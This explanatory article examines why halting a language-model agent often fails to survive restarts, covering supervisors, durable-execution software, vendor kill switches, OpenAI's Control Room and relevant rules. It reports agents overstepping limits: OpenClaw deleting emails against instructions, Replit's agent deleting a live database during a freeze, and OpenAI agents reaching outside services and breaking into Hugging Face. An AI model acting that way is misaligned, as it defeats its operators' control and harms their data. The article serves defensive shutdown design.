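In a *language-model agent*, a program sends text to a language model, and the model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as sending an email. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The model usually keeps nothing between exchanges, so the task and the record of progress are stored in the text and in files. The work may also be spread over several computers, with no single wire carrying all of it.

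| Part of the agent | What a restart erases | What a restart brings back | What must be held for the halt to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (the running program) | Its working memory and current step | The program, if other software starts it | Permission to start |
| Conversation text | Anything nobody saved | The last saved copy, including the original task | A check outside the text |
| Memory files | Usually nothing | Old notes, plans and instructions | The files, until someone has reviewed them |
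| Scheduled jobs | Usually nothing | The next run, at its usual time | The schedule, switched off |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | Copies in working memory | Copies in files or from a key service | Refusal by the services that accept them |
| Other agents | Nothing on other computers | Their results, retries and requests | A halt that covers delegated work |

Any of these parts may be able to reactivate the others. For example, a scheduled job can start the process, which loads the conversation and reads the keys. If staff have an independent 5 percent chance of overlooking each of the six parts, they have about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of overlooking at least one.

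Other agents are probably the easiest part of a shutdown to overlook. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticizes risk guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating a shutdown as though it ended a single entity. Before it is shut down, an agent may have delegated tasks, given out access keys and started parallel work, and shutting down that agent doesn't reverse any of this.

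### Instructions that were never a latch

People often try to restrain an agent by telling it what not to do. Two well-known incidents show how weak this is.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other services. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes, as she recounts in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

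Yue's explanation was *compaction*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent replaces the older parts with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. The method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

The evidence for the incident is Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) raises the possibility that none of it was real, but that seems unlikely because she was admitting an embarrassing mistake. The cause is less certain, because Yue had tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files but said she might have missed one.

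Compaction can erase an instruction while the program keeps running, much as a restart erases an ordinary variable. Yue's instruction was never a latch, though, because nothing outside the model enforced it. Her later messages telling the agent to stop also failed, but they were new, so compaction is a poor explanation for that.

OpenClaw had a built-in command that might have worked. According to a reply that PC Gamer quotes, sending only the word "stop" makes the agent abort its current task, and the user has to repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Yue had tried longer phrases. The "stop" command isn't a latch either, since it ends one task and leaves the agent free to begin the next.

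Afterwards the agent said it would make her request a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the agent wrote the rule in a memory file, which survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the model still has to read and follow it.

The other incident involved Replit, whose agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted a live database of business contacts during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had declared the freeze by telling the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologized.

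The freeze was an instruction, and Replit's agent still had the access it needed to change the database, so the incident can be explained without a restart or compaction. Lemkin complained that the product had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits what the agent can reach whether or not it retains an instruction.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. The company also added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. The pause doesn't rely on the agent's memory, so it is much closer to a latch than the training is.

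### Why killing the process isn't enough

Yue's last resort was to kill the processes. On many servers this works only briefly, because they run a *supervisor*, a program that restarts other programs when they stop. A supervisor keeps a list of what should be running. Let wanted(t) be 1 while the agent is on that list:

running(t+1) = wanted(t)

Killing the process sets running to 0, but wanted is still 1, so the agent is back at the next step. A lasting halt has to change the list or add a latch that the supervisor obeys:

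running(t+1) = wanted(t) AND NOT E(t)

On Linux computers the supervisor is usually systemd. The table assumes an agent that systemd starts at every boot and restarts whenever it stops.

| What the operator does | Does the supervisor restart it? | Does it start at the next boot? | Can another program start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops the service | No | Yes | Yes |
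| Stops and disables the service | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Stops and masks the service | No | No | No |

Masking makes every attempt to start the service fail until someone unmasks it, so it is the only one of these actions that works as a full latch. It applies to only one service on one computer, so it doesn't stop a copy of the agent elsewhere.

Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has two restart policies that closely resemble the two kinds of burner lockout. If an operator stops a container under the "always" policy, it starts again when Docker itself restarts, for example after a reboot, so the lockout is volatile. Under "unless-stopped", the container stays stopped through that restart, so the lockout is non-volatile. An operator who types the stop command sees the same result under either policy.

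*Durable-execution* software restores the work as well as the program. Restate, for example, records each step an agent completes in a journal. After a crash, it uses the journal to continue where the agent left off, without repeating finished steps. This is useful when a computer fails three hours into an agent's work, but the software also treats a killed process as a fault to recover from.

The remedy is to give the order to the durable-execution software instead. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes several such orders. *Pause* stops the agent where it is until someone sends *resume*. *Cancel* lets the agent's code clean up or undo its work, then marks the execution as failed. Each execution keeps the same ID through crashes and new versions of the software, so a pause should outlast a restart of the agent process.

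Pause is the better choice in an emergency. Cancel may lead the agent to take new actions to undo what it did, and if its reasoning was faulty, the undoing may be faulty too. A cancelled execution can also start again, because Restate has a separate restart command for failed executions. A person or a program can send either the restart or the resume command, so the software alone doesn't ensure that a human decided to let the agent run again.

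Restarting an agent partway through a task can also preserve the results of an earlier mistake. In one of Restate's examples, an AI agent reads an insurance claim, gets approval from three human reviewers and then fails while converting currencies. Staff fix the fault and restart from that step, which keeps all three approvals and saves the reviewers' time. But if staff had halted the agent because it misread the claim, the same restart would keep approvals based on the misreading. The old switch positions at Duane Arnold caused a similar problem.

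### A worked example

Suppose an agent issues refunds for an online shop. The times and numbers here are invented.

- At 13:55 it saves its state, which lists 40 refunds still to pay.
- By 14:00 it has paid six of them. An employee notices that it is refunding customers who never returned their goods, and halts it.
- At 14:20 the computer reboots to install an update.
- At 15:00 a scheduled job starts the agent from the state saved at 13:55.

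If the employee halted the agent by writing "stop issuing refunds until I say so" in the conversation, the agent resumes issuing refunds after the restart. The message came five minutes after the last save, so the restored conversation doesn't contain it. If a later save had included the message, the model would probably have obeyed it, but it might have taken the scheduled job's instruction to process the refund queue as permission to resume.

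If the halt is recorded in a file on the same computer, it survives a reboot, and the agent stays halted as long as its start-up code checks for the file. But cloud companies often replace a computer instead of rebooting it, and the replacement may start with an empty disk. If the code treats a missing file as "not halted", the refunds resume. Treating a missing file as "halted" avoids this, as in the fuel valve design, but then someone has to approve every new computer.

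The third possibility is an outside service that records the halt and also issues the keys the agent needs to make payments. When the agent starts at 15:00, the service denies its request for a key, so it can't make payments even if it has no record of the halt and its start-up code never checks for one.

| What happens at 15:00 | Halt in the conversation | Halt in a local file | Halt in an outside service that withholds keys |
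|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts on the same computer | Refunds resume | Held, if the code checks the file | Held |
| Agent starts on a new computer with an empty disk | Refunds resume | Refunds resume, if a missing file means "not halted" | Held |
| Start-up code doesn't check for a halt | Refunds resume | Refunds resume | Held |
| Scheduled job registers the agent under a new name | Refunds resume | Held, if the code checks the file | Refunds resume, if the halt names only the old agent |

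The last row shows the outside service's weak point. The service has to attach the halt to something that stays the same when the agent restarts, such as the refund task or the account that pays for it. Otherwise, a routine restart could make the agent look like a new one with no halt on record.

Another weakness is that if the agent had saved a key that lasts a day, the key would still work at 15:00, even though the service had stopped issuing new ones. The service therefore needs to cancel existing keys, or issue only keys that expire quickly. Even with a one-hour key, an agent that makes one payment every two seconds could make up to 1,800 payments after the halt. Cancelling or withholding keys also blocks only actions that require a key, so the agent could still delete files on its own computer.

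Even a correct release can cause errors if the agent loads an old state. Suppose a manager fixes the fault and releases the agent at 16:00, and the agent loads the state from 13:55. That state still lists all 40 refunds as due, so the agent pays the six customers twice unless the payment company rejects duplicates. A durable-execution journal would probably prevent the double payments, because it records each step as it finishes, but it wouldn't show which of the 34 remaining customers had returned their goods.

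### Coordinated shutdown

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes *coordinated shutdown*, a shutdown that covers everything an agent has started. Lu is writing about tests of advanced AI systems, where evaluators may relax some safeguards to see what an agent does, but the principle applies equally to the refund agent.

Before anything goes wrong, the environment keeps a record of each task that an agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions each task uses. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses this record to cancel running and waiting tasks, switch off schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, their work may have to stop too.

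Some steps must come before stopping the agent. The agent might have set up a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal ends. Stopping the agent would then trigger the task, so the controller has to disable the task first. If the agent runs a service that people need, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

A separate verifier then checks for processes still running, tasks still waiting and access that still works. This would catch the refund agent's 15:00 job. When the danger is urgent, Lu wants the verifier to check after the shutdown so that it doesn't cause a delay.

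Testing can resume only after people have considered the verifier's findings. Restarting also requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the agent will reuse. These conditions are stricter than requiring only that someone press a release button. At the refund company, a manager could press the button at 16:00 without opening the saved state, but a review of that state would have a good chance of finding the six payments.

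An agent that could change the record of its own halt might be able to clear the halt, so the record and the shutdown controls have to be out of its reach.

Lu describes a design but does not test it, so the article gives no evidence of how often such a shutdown would miss something. The shutdown depends on complete records, and if they have gaps, the controller has to stop more than necessary, including unrelated tasks. Stopping quickly can also conflict with disabling triggers in the right order. Revoking outside access first would often be a sensible compromise, since a task that starts without access can do less harm. A shutdown also may not be able to undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending information to another company.

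### Stop controls on the market

Companies now sell or publish "kill switches" for agents. These switches differ in what they block, and few suppliers explain what happens after a restart.

Cohorte AI, which makes monitoring software for agents, is the exception. Its *Kill Switches* warns that without saved state a restart clears every kill, and the agent "comes back alive". If the user specifies a file, the software saves the state there after each kill or revival. If the user's program also loads that file when it starts, the agent stays killed until someone explicitly revives it. This is the same local-file method as in the worked example, and it also depends on the disk and the start-up code.

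A more basic problem is that the halt may do little to stop the agent, even if it survives a restart. As Cohorte AI describes the mechanism, the monitor discards events from a killed agent without storing them, and the function that receives the events returns the same empty result whether or not the agent has been killed. An agent's program could therefore keep working unless its author had written it to check whether it had been killed and stop. The monitor would have no record of what the agent did after the kill.

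MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, places its Agent Kill Switch between agents and models. An operator can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's whole account. MuleSoft promises that none of its model proxies, which carry agents' traffic to models, will then serve the agent, and that automated retries will have no effect. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the switch also blocks the credentials the agent needs.

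This resembles the outside service in the worked example, and it ought to survive a reboot of the agent's computer, though MuleSoft doesn't say that it does. MuleSoft also doesn't say whether a halt on one "agent instance" would cover a new instance that a scheduled job starts, or what happens if the proxies restart.

An operator ends the halt with a command called Restore, which returns the agent to the exact state it was in before. MuleSoft argues that people will halt agents sooner if a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. That is a good argument when the alarm is false, but one of the company's examples is an agent manipulated by a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads. Restoring that agent's exact state could also restore the instructions. Lu's review of saved state would take longer than a few seconds, but it is meant for this kind of case.

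ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, has a kill switch for the triggers that start AI agents. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) explains that the switch looks for triggers that fire repeatedly on the same records. By default, it responds only after at least 25 records have each set off the agent five times a day for three days in a row, which is at least 375 runs. The default mode only sends warnings, while a stricter mode turns the trigger off until someone enables it again. The switch is meant to prevent wasted spending, and a slow response may be fine for that purpose.

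| Supplier | What the halt blocks | What ends it | What the supplier says about restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorte AI | The monitor's handling of the agent's events | A revive command | Halt survives if the program saves and reloads it, and otherwise ends |
| MuleSoft | Traffic to models and other agents, and credentials | The Restore command | Nothing |
| ServiceNow | The trigger that starts the agent | Someone re-enabling the trigger | Nothing |

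### OpenAI's halt orders

OpenAI has built a halt mechanism into the service that supplies model output to its own researchers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on November 9, 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Each job asks Control Room for an identification number when it starts, and sends that number with every request to a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before answering. When someone orders a halt, Control Room records the job as terminated and the engines refuse its requests. Let up be 1 while Control Room is working:

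allowed(job) = up AND registered(job) AND NOT terminated(job)

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI chose the inference engines for the halt because researchers' own code is scattered and changes often. The halt therefore doesn't rely on the job stopping itself. The job's process may keep running without any model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program the model had already written and launched might also continue, since it needs nothing more from the model.

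If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. As with the unreadable record in the fuel valve design, missing information is a reason to halt. One failure can therefore stop all the research jobs Control Room covers, which seems acceptable because an experiment can usually wait. The rule already applied in November to all research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The company also searches continually for engines that someone has started without the check.

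A process that restarts and sends its old number should still get no output. But a job gets its number when it starts, so a researcher or a supervisor that relaunches the same code might get a new number with no halt attached. It is unclear from Diario TI's detailed account whether Control Room would refuse the relaunched job. OpenAI requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe. Suspending the safety case along with the job would close this gap, if the system allows it.

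The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that the engines use instead of checking permission for every request. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

People can delay a halt far longer than the cache does. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and nobody was sure whether it should, so it continued for about two and a half hours until staff ended it by hand. Control Room's timing starts only when someone orders a halt, so it would not have shortened the discussion about whether to stop the run.

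Axios reports that OpenAI's responders are supposed to pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes, which makes halting the default when people are undecided. If they had done this in September, the run would have ended roughly two hours earlier.

OpenAI has also described an earlier halt. When its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, it paused research runs that could execute code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. This is close to what Lu asks for, and much slower than pressing a single button.

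According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar check in hardware in 2024, with AI chips that would run only with a valid license. An agent restarted on such a chip would still need a license, although an unexpired one might let it continue.

### Rules that only require a stop

Microsoft instead trains the model to accept a halt. Its draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, in The Indian Express, reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must count any violation of the code as a failure.

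A model's willingness to accept shutdown could make a halt more likely to work at first, but it can't make the halt last, because the model doesn't control whether a supervisor restarts it. If it restarts without a record of the halt, it may resume the task without intending to resist. The reported provisions don't address this case, so a company that followed them would still need a latch outside the model.

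The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't require the system to stay halted, and it doesn't mention restarts or a separate step to release the halt. The EU's machinery law, by contrast, requires a stop command to stay in effect until somebody specifically overrides it. It seems reasonable to read "safe state" as one that a reboot doesn't end, but Article 14 leaves that interpretation to the provider.

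Two technical standards published in 2024 address related problems. ISO/IEC TS 8200 concerns the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope includes observing a system's state, moving it between states and transferring control, for example from the system to a person. IEEE 7009 deals with fail-safe design for autonomous systems, including ways to measure and certify how well a system fails safely. Neither the scope of TS 8200 nor the abstract of IEEE 7009 mentions keeping a halt in force through a restart.

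A buyer who wants that property should therefore ask for it in the contract and test it. The test for the refund agent would be to halt it, reboot its computer, wait for the scheduled job and see whether any money moves. The tester should repeat this on a new computer with an empty disk, because a halt stored only in a local file could pass the first test and fail the second.
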